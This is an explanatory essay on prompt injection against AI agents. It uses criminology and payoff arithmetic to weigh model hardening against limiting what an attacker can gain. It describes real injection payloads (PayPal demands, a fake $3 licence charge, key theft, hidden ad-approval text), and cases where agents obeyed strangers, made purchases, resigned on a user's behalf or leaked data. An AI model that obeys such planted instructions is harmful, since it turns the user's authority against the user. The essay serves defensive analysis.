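# Reducing the payoff of attacking AI agents: what criminology predicts about where attackers go next

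## What is an attack on an AI agent, and what would reduce its payoff?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read and send email, operate a web browser, run code or make payments on someone's behalf, and an attacker who influences it can use some of those abilities. Developers can harden the agent, which means training it or filtering what it reads so that attackers fool it less often. They can also limit what it can be made to do, so that an attacker who fools it gains very little. Criminologists have studied for decades what happens when cars, houses and shops stop being worth the effort to target, and several of the terms below come from their work.

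### How a stranger gives an agent orders

A language model on its own only produces text, and the software around it turns it into an agent. In the setup described by the security firm Quarkslab, an application passes the user's message to the model, which decides whether it needs a tool. A tool is ordinary code with a fixed function, such as fetching a database record. The result goes back to the model, which decides what to do next.

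The user's request, the web pages the agent opens, the emails it reads and the results of its tools all reach the model as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model, unlike a database engine, has no internal boundary between commands and the data they operate on, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Anyone who can write text that the agent will read can therefore try to give it instructions.

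In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping to make it serve someone other than its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a fairly harmless example. A user asks an agent to find apartments that meet certain criteria, and one listing contains text telling the AI to pick that listing whatever the user prefers. If the trick works, the user gets a poor recommendation.

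The person who wrote the listing didn't have to break into anything, because they were entitled to decide what it contained. In the terms of *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), they had no authority to redefine the user's task, and the agent failed to distinguish authority over the listing from authority over the task. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent, whereas in a direct injection a malicious user types the instruction in.

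### The compiler and the billing file

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. The staff gave it a licence to write to files in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could store those statistics there.

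The company's billing file was in SYSX as well. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence to write there and allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing information.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and making it refuse the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it carried some authority from the customer and some from its licence, with no way to indicate which it was using for which job. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two,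 but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token to give the compiler, and could not make it write there just by knowing the file's name.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents with the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to access the salary database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee gets the benefit of the agent's access. Indirect injection works the same way, except that the attacker is an outsider and the misused authority is usually the user's.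 According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the severity of the result depends on how much authority is available to the agent at that moment.

Security writers disagree about how far this can be fixed. Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant and got it to reveal another patient's history by asking for it. A stricter instruction to the model blocked the direct request, but a comment hidden in a web page about a diabetes study got the model to reveal the record again. Quarkslab then stopped the leak by changing the tool to check the patient number against the identity of the logged-in user. It concluded that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem, which smarter models will not fix. David C is more pessimistic and calls language models "inherently confusable".

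Both can be right. The check in the tool works because a programmer can write down in advance who may see which record. Suppose instead that the assistant could send email, and the hidden comment told it to email the patient's own record to a stranger. An identity check would allow this, because the patient is entitled to take every step.

### What an agent holds and what it may do

The customer in Hardy's case did damage only through the compiler's permissions, and the compiler itself held nothing to steal. An AI agent may have permissions that an attacker can use, hold something worth stealing, or both.

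Stored value means things an attacker can take from an agent and use elsewhere, such as keys, data or funds. Delegated authority means what the agent may do on someone's behalf. The apartment search involves only delegated authority, because the attacker wants the agent's recommendation and has no use for anything in its memory. Another of OpenAI's examples involves both. A user asks an agent to deal with the night's email, and one message tricks it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The statements are stored value, and the attacker gets them through the agent's authority to search the mailbox and send mail.

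An attacker who steals a key from an agent can use it from their own computer, even after the user has switched the agent off, or sell it. An attacker who borrows the agent's authority can use it only through the agent, within the agent's permissions, and for as long as they can keep steering it. The two attacks also call for different protection. If a shopping agent holds a card number, its developer can move the number to a separate payment service so that an attacker has no number to copy, but a hidden instruction can still make the agent buy the wrong things.

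The line between stored value and authority is not perfectly sharp. An agent with permission to create new access keys may hold none until an attacker gets it to make one. Removing stored value from such an agent accomplishes little, because an attacker can use its authority to create more.

### Changing the opportunity

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate opportunity for it rather than the offender. It grew partly out of British government research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. Clarke (1997) recounts in *Situational Crime Prevention* that whether a youth ran away from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on the youth's personality or background. This suggested that changing how an institution was run might prevent misconduct there, and perhaps that a similar approach could prevent crime elsewhere. Clarke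 defines situational prevention as using measures aimed at highly specific kinds of crime. For example, burglars after jewellery may call for different precautions than burglars after televisions.

Clarke's first catalogue of techniques had twelve, all of which raised the effort or risk of a crime or cut its rewards. Four ways of removing excuses followed. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) then extended the list to 25 and added a family of techniques for reducing provocations, in reply to Richard Wortley's criticism that situations can supply the motive for a crime as well as the chance to commit it. The everyday examples in this table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*; the counterparts for agents are only illustrations.

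| Family | Everyday example | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Steering-column locks | Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages |
| Raise risk | Burglar alarms | Logging tool calls and investigating failed ones |
| Reduce rewards | Removable car radios | Keeping keys and card numbers where the agent cannot reach them |
| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues and polite service | Giving job applicants a way to contest an automated rejection |
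| Remove excuses | "Private Property" signs | Published rules on what websites may address to agents |

Hardening belongs to the first row of the catalogue, where "target harden" is the first technique listed. Reward removal, which means taking away what an offender hopes to gain or making it useless, belongs to the third row, whose five techniques range from concealing targets to denying benefits. It may be less familiar than hardening even in ordinary policing. According to the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), the measures against neighbourhood crime in its guidance mostly raise effort or risk.

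### When an attempt pays

All of this assumes that offenders weigh what they stand to gain. For crime on the internet, Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put the condition in one line: an attacker who wants money needs an average gain greater than the cost. The average runs over every attempt, failures included. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the gain from a success and c the cost of trying, including the risk of being caught, the payoff of an attempt is

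p × V − c

and the attempt is worthwhile only if this is positive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one attempt in a thousand works, a success brings $50, and each attempt costs two cents. The expected gain per attempt is then five cents and the payoff is three. Hardening that halves the success rate cuts the payoff to half a cent, which is still a profit. Cutting the gain from a success to $10 instead turns the payoff into a loss of one cent. Halving that gain would have the same effect as halving the success rate, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either approach. The choice depends on how far defenders can change each number and whether attackers can reverse the change.

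V is easy to overestimate because, as Herley points out, access is hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password also needs a go-between who will take the reversible payment and send on an irreversible one, and each go-between can be used only once or twice. By anecdotal accounts, stolen credentials have sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. V can also differ from the victim's loss. When David C writes that the best hope is to reduce "the likelihood or impact of attacks", likelihood corresponds to p, but impact is harm to the victim. Tymshare lost its billing records, but Hardy does not record what the customer gained, if anything. A backup copy would have spared the company most of the harm without changing the customer's gain.

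The cost c includes the work of finding someone worth attacking. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, so the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. If most agents held nothing of value, attackers would face this kind of search, which would protect even the agents that still held something. The argument is weaker for attacks that don't require choosing a target, such as text on a public web page, which reaches every agent that opens the page and adds almost nothing to c for each one.

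These quantities are also the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. Clarke's version of rational choice allows for rushed decisions and poor information, and for rewards such as status and excitement. An attacker who does not know that an agent's keys are gone will keep trying to steal them, and one who only wants to embarrass a company may not care whether the agent has keys.

To attract a calculating attacker, an attack must be profitable and must pay more than the attacker's best alternative, which might be another agent, a phishing email to a person, or a lawful job. The hardened agent still has a payoff of half a cent. If phishing people nets one cent per attempt, the attacker will leave the agent alone even though attacking it is profitable, but will keep attacking it if nothing else pays. If the agent's payoff falls below zero, the attacker will move to another option that pays,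 or give up if there is none.

Displacement is offending that shifts to another place, time, target, method or offence because of a preventive measure, a definition close to the one in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*. It is possible when offenders have an alternative. Clarke and Weisburd argue in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that offenders are more likely to move when other crimes offer roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort, and that a move is never inevitable. Diffusion of benefits is the reverse of displacement, a fall in crime against targets that the measure did not cover. This would happen if attackers heard that agents seldom carry keys any more and stopped attacking the ones that still do.

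## What do attackers gain from AI agents today?

Attackers can gain six main things from an AI agent: credentials, money, private data, computing time, influence over what it tells people, and use of the actions it can take. Surveys of the public web suggest that few people who write instructions for agents are trying to steal anything. Most want to confuse or keep out the software reading their pages, or to get a favourable mention from it. Researchers have also found attempts to take payments and keys, many of them crude. By July 2026 criminals were advertising tools for stealing data through email and calendar assistants, attacks that surveys of web pages do not cover.

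### What there is to take

Credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone into other systems, are valuable to attackers, who look for them in the text that people send to AI systems. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, published in November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts, each containing its own fake secrets, and reported that attackers had used such secrets at three AI providers. This shows a demand for credentials, though it was not a case of prompt injection.

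An agent may hold money itself, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, or may only have permission to spend the user's. The difference may not matter to an attacker, but it should matter to the developer, because an agent can work without holding much money, while a shopping agent needs permission to spend.

Private data has become easier to reach through AI because organisations have put AI into their email, documents, code and browsers, as Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) points out. Employees can also expose private data by typing it into prompts. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% in a year.

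Running a language model costs money, so an attacker could profit by getting someone else's agent to do their own work. None of the surveys described below has a category for this. The closest cases they report are instructions that waste computing time, such as one that sends the agent to a page that never finishes loading.

Attackers can use AI agents to influence recommendations, search results and decisions such as whether to approve an advertisement, or to take actions such as deleting files and sending messages. Both uses depend on the authority delegated to the agent, so they would still be possible if every key were removed.

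### Mostly pranks and keep-out signs

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one of the first large counts of prompt injections on real websites, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also searched 3,346 snapshots from two services that scan machines connected to the internet. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 31,206 matches, then removed tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed the subject. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 120,000 contained an injection.

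The injections probably come from far fewer than 15,387 people, since they follow only 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the total. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on half of the 2,042 hosts. About 80% of the injections are in content from the site's own operator, so the typical author has not sneaked text onto a stranger's page.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by what each seemed meant to achieve:

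| Objective | Injections | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it produce nonsense |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Stop it reusing personal information or copyrighted text |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | Make a bot give itself away, for example in a sign-up form |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Make it do something unrelated |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Promote a product, a source or a job candidate |
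| Steal data | 13 | Reveal secrets or the developer's own instructions |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an injection could have several objectives. Only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to steal data. Nine of them targeted the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and four targeted other secrets. A further 157 injections, which the table includes under disruption, were meant to run commands, such as one to delete a database.

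Most of these injections would serve their purpose even if agents had no credentials. A site owner who wants to stop AI companies copying biographies gains when the copying fails, and a restaurant that wants a glowing summary gains when a customer reads it. Many of the injections also date from a time when few agents could spend money. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, in late 2024, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

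The method may miss some thefts, however, because it searches for well-known phrases, and a careful thief might instead present a payment as an ordinary step in a set of instructions. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, since the search could also miss heavily disguised text, text in other languages and anything behind a login.

They also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When the pages were plain text, small models followed the injection in 8% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 0.2% to 1.1% for formats that kept more of the page's structure. That structure can reveal that text is hidden from human readers. But it also made some pages too long for some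 models to process, so part of the apparent resistance came from failed runs.

This test doesn't show that 8% of requests for money would succeed, which would be a high rate for a fraudster. The models' only task was to write a summary, and most of the injections asked for something silly. A model that can be persuaded to produce random numbers may still refuse to send a stranger money. The test gives a rough value of p, the chance of success, for attacks whose V, the attacker's gain, was usually close to zero.

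Google published a similar scan in April 2026, using several monthly editions of Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and checked those by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. A few were meant to steal data, though the example Google showed was a website author's experiment. Others were meant to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

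The malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several hundred.

Google explained the low level of serious attacks by saying that attackers "tend to engage based on cost/benefit considerations". Injection used to be difficult, and even when an AI system followed an injected instruction, it often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. Google expects this to change because more capable agents are more valuable targets and because attackers can now use agents themselves. In the payoff formula, p and V are rising while c, the cost of an attempt, is falling. This is Google's judgement rather than a finding, since a scan of web pages cannot show why people wrote them. If Google is right, developers who reduce V would be changing one of the things attackers care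 about.

A count from later in the year shows little sign of a surge, at least in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display headers, but an agent's tools may pass them on to the model. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition and found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless directions to other files. Injection attempts appeared on 30 sites, and 22 of those were pranks. The few that requested real actions could work only if the agent had the necessary abilities, such as access to a database. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells protection for agents and would have little reason to play down the threat.

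### Requests for money and keys

Companies that monitor the web for threats report a larger share of serious attempts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 28.6% of the injections it had detected were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and about 6% to make unauthorised transactions. These percentages cover what Unit 42's own systems detected, so they aren't directly comparable with counts from a public archive.

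One injection told the agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, one to sign the user up for a paid plan, one to make a donation and one to buy a pair of running shoes. Another, on a personal website, asked for a company's contact data. Unit 42 also described a scam advertisement, first reported in December 2025, whose page contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. The scammer needed only the reviewer's approval, so the attack did not depend on the reviewer holding any keys. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of the trick working on an ad checker in actual use.

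In April, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* added examples of financial fraud, data destruction and key theft from live sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of them. One payload was meant to obtain a $5,000 payment through PayPal, another to steal an API key (a password that programs use to reach a service), and a third to delete files. A milder one was meant to make the AI credit a particular consultant and refer readers to them.

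Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani took the exact sum and detailed steps in the $5,000 demand as evidence that its author meant it for immediate use. He may be right, but Unit 42 had described a demand for the same sum through the same payment service a month earlier, and the two companies may well have found the same person's work. The attempted key theft could have come from a contest or an exercise, because it included an instruction to the AI not to give away "the flag", the term hacking competitions use for the hidden prize. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across sites suggested organised tooling.

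The clearest case of someone trying to make a living from agents involves much smaller sums. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a website posing as the documentation for programming software. An agent looking for help with a coding problem might find the site through a search engine and read hidden text saying that the software needed a $3 developer licence, payable by card or with a similar amount of cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site produced a fake licence key to make the purchase seem successful.

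Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each connected to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites requested small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. One of Zscaler's sites is the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had reported in March. The same attacker seems to have been trying several pretexts over months, which looks more like a business than a prank. A $3 charge also has an advantage over a $5,000 one, because a user might not question it and a modest spending limit would not block it.

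To see whether the trick could work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, put it in a closed test environment with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four models bought the licence, two of them Meta's Llama models and two Google's Gemini models. The test does not measure how often the attack would succeed against real users, who use different models and may have to approve each purchase.

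In a second campaign that Zscaler found, the attacker sought influence. The campaign's website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text told AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site. The attacker presumably hoped that an AI would send people there. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as legitimate, each in a different version of the test, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

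### Tools for the inbox

An agent that reads email can receive an attacker's text without visiting any website, and its mailbox may contain much more worth stealing than a public web page. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, reports that criminals on closed forums were advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Prices started at about $150 a month.

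Most of the samples Proofpoint examined were aimed at theft. The email and the invitation were designed to steal financial data, the PDF to steal spreadsheets, and an advertisement for display on web pages to steal passwords from the user's files. The invitation needed no cooperation from the victim, because the calendar software added it automatically and an assistant might then read it while summarising the day. In the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to steal data. Part of the difference may be that sellers advertise whatever sounds lucrative, but attackers are also more likely to find a company's accounts in an inbox than on the web at large.

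A price list shows what sellers think they can charge for. A $150 monthly subscription is cheap if even one attempt yields something valuable, but if each success earns $3, the buyer would need 50 a month to cover it. Proofpoint called the tools experimental and doubted that an agent would act on the text in the sample PDF at all. It also wrote that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation rather than attacks in the wild. It speculated that criminals had not switched to targeting AI systems in large numbers because deceiving people still worked so well.

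There is some evidence that such emails have since appeared outside the forums. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants. An attacker who already sends phishing emails can add a few hidden lines for the assistant with almost no extra effort.

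Check Point Research's detections of long malicious prompts also rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Check Point reads this as a sign of more indirect injection, because instructions hidden in documents and web pages tend to be longer than what a user types. But people pasting long jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its safety rules) into a chatbot could produce the same pattern without attacking anyone's agent.

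Proofpoint, Barracuda, Check Point, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against the attacks they describe, as does Unit 42's parent company. This gives them a reason to publish alarming examples, so their percentages are a poor guide to how common theft is among all attempts. It doesn't suggest that they invented the examples, which are often specific enough for others to check.

### Known losses

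Attackers have planted instructions for AI agents, but there is little evidence that these have earned anyone money. Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the scam asked for, and Zscaler suggested that they might have come from earlier attacks. The website also showed the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of exactly the right amount would not have proved that an agent made it.

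Some accounts nevertheless report losses from these attempts. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's own report does not establish any losses, because all the agent payments it describes took place in Zscaler's test environment, with no real funds.

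Actual losses could still be considerable, because the surveys are poorly suited to finding them. A crawl of public pages would not have recorded the misuse of Meta's support assistant, or the compromise of LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to language models. It also doesn't cover companies' mailboxes or internal documents, where the more valuable data is. Victims may not realise they have been attacked. Someone who finds a $3 charge for a developer licence could easily assume it is legitimate, and a company whose email assistant has sent a spreadsheet to a stranger may have no reason to check.

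## Why not rely on making the agent a better judge?

Agents have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21% in one generation of models. But OpenAI does not expect to eliminate the problem, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A limit on what an attacker can take still holds after hundreds of attempts. Unlike such a limit, a well-trained agent may also turn down harmful instructions that nobody thought to guard against.

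### How developers harden an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for weaknesses in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type as its user would. OpenAI trained a second language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training reinforces whatever succeeds. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this feedback to revise the injection over several rounds before producing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the kinds of attack that worked.

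Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, because OpenAI does not disclose it. OpenAI can also send an improved model to every Atlas user, so an attacker whose text stops working must spend time or money finding a replacement. Hardening therefore raises c, the cost of attacking, as well as lowering p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised people to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need for the task, which reduces what an attacker could gain. David C took a similar position that month in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, hoping only to make attacks less likely or less damaging. The security expert Bruce Schneier had been blunter in August 2025: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted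 in Willison, 2025).

### Current test results

Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports that Astra scored 99.79% for resisting indirect injection, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% against direct attempts by a user to override the developer's instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol, Astra's sister model, matched it against direct attacks but let through nearly 3% of indirect ones. A developer who chose Sol over Astra would accept about 14 times as many failures against indirect injection.

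Anthropic has reported progress too. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. In coding tasks, adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, had Anthropic's best result up to then on an external injection benchmark run by the testing company Gray Swan. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

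The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in two environments. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

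| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
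| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Average per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Average per query | 0.21% |

The two companies used different attacks and different tasks, so we can't tell from the table whether Claude or GPT is safer. OpenAI's score may also overstate Astra's resistance to attack, because the company both trains and tests Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. A model trained this way could learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks without learning to resist others. The tests OpenAI commissioned from Gray Swan help address this, because an outside attacker is less likely to use the same methods as GPT-Red.

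A very high score may even mean the test has become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which anyone has successfully attacked Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's latest models. The company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is true, a developer relying on the other benchmarks would have concluded that the model was immune.

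People also keep finding ways around defences in finished products. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported in June that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. And a new model is not always harder to fool than the last. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it reported that resistance to jailbreaks had declined (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Jailbreaks come from the user rather than from a web page, so this doesn't show that resistance to indirect injection also fell, but it does show that developers can make a model less robust while improving it in other ways.

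### Two hundred attempts

Imagine two agents, each with access to money. The first is well hardened, so an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, but a successful attacker gets $5,000. The second is easier to fool, with a 10% success rate, but its developer has capped what an attacker can get at $500. One attempt against either agent is worth $50 on average.

Now suppose that the attacker can take the money only once but can keep trying until they get it. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the attacker's average gain, before costs, is

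V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where V is the amount they get if they succeed.

| Attempts | 1% chance of $5,000 | 10% chance of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $478 | $326 |
| 50 | $1,975 | $497 |
| 200 | $4,330 | $500 |

After 200 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of having fooled the hardened agent at least once, which makes the average gain about $4,330. They have almost certainly fooled the agent with the $500 limit too, but have gained only $500. More attempts increase the chance of getting past the hardening but don't raise the limit. Combining the 1% success rate with the $500 limit would reduce the average gain from 200 attempts to $433.

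An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed will need 100 attempts on average against the hardened agent and ten against the other. If each attempt costs $1, their average profit is $4,900 from the first agent and $490 from the second. If each attempt costs more than $50, neither agent is worth attacking. In this example, both kinds of protection make attacks unprofitable at the same cost per attempt, but when attacks are still profitable, a persistent attacker takes ten times as much from the hardened agent.

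The break-even point also shows how good hardening would have to be on its own. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, modelled a population of attackers and defenders and found that attacking a defended target stops paying when the defence blocks more than a certain share of attacks:

1 − c/V

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, an invented figure. The agent would have to resist 99.9996% of attacks to make a $5,000 prize unprofitable, and 99.996% for a $500 prize. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.79% would be enough only if a success were worth less than about $9.50. Most real attackers are probably less skilled than GPT-Red, so in practice Astra might protect considerably larger prizes. But the required score rises as attempts get cheaper, and the last fractions of a percent may be the hardest to gain.

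### Where the example fails

Real attempts are seldom independent. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra is an average over individual queries, and if each query had an independent 0.21% chance of going wrong, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that this kind of calculation overstates the risk. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight, but it took 200. One likely explanation is that some tasks were easy to exploit and others hard, so most later attempts were made on the hard ones. In the extreme case, where an agent either always falls for an attack or never does, repeating it gains the attacker nothing, and both agents in the example would lose $50 on average regardless of the number of attempts.

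Attackers can also learn from their failures, as OpenAI's attacking model does, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. The Opus results don't rule this out, but they do show that persistence helped, since the success rate more than quadrupled between the first attempt and the last.

The example also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. If the agent's provider noticed the failed attempts and cut the attacker off after ten, the average losses would be $478 and $326, which are much closer together. Hardening and detection work well together because the more attempts an attacker needs, the more chances a defender has to notice. Stopping the attacker is harder with indirect injection, because the attacker may have no account to suspend. Someone who puts instructions on a web page can wait for agents to visit, and the provider has to recognise the text itself.

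The most serious problem is that the attacker may be able to steal from the same agent more than once. If the owner tops up the account after every theft, 200 attempts will bring in an average of $10,000 from either agent, and the lower limit has no advantage. A limit of $500 per purchase does little if the attacker can make the agent buy something every hour, and a limit of $500 a day allows losses of $5,000 in ten days. To work as it does in the example, a limit has to cap the total the attacker can take before someone notices.

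The same is true if the attacker makes one attempt against each of 200 agents with separate accounts. On average, two of the hardened agents would lose $5,000 each, or 20 of the others would lose $500 each. The attacker earns $10,000 either way, though an individual owner might much prefer the smaller loss. The repeated-attempts argument is therefore strongest for one valuable target that an attacker can attack repeatedly, such as a company's email assistant, and weak for a malicious web page that many agents each visit once.

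### Harms that a limit would miss

To limit what an attacker can gain, a developer first has to think of what an attacker might want. OpenAI's automated attacker found a goal that would be easy to overlook. It placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Removing the user's passwords and bank details would not have stopped this attack, which used only the agent's permission to send email. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant agent.

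*Agents of Chaos* reports a wider range of unexpected failures. Researchers tested agents with impersonation, social engineering, attempts to exhaust resources, and injections placed in files and memory. In 11 case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, got stuck in loops, consumed resources without limit and passed libellous claims to other agents. A developer could cap computing time fairly easily, but might not think to list libel among the things an attacker could want. Training doesn't depend on such a list in the same way. An agent that has learned to ask whether an instruction serves its user may reject a kind of attack that its developers never considered, although the training might also fail to carry over to new attacks.

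Hardening can also leave an agent's abilities intact. Taking away permission to send email would have prevented the resignation but made the agent useless for answering email. OpenAI says it trains its models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. This training has drawbacks, because the agent has to work out which instructions are malicious. A user who asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on a website wants it to obey instructions written by a stranger. An agent that is too suspicious will refuse to help, while one that is too trusting could install something harmful.

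Use and misuse often differ only in whether the user would want the action. An identity check would not stop Quarkslab's medical assistant from emailing a patient's own record to a stranger. A rule against sending records to new addresses would stop it, but would also keep a patient who had just changed doctors from sending their record to the new one. The agent has to understand what the patient is trying to do to tell these cases apart.

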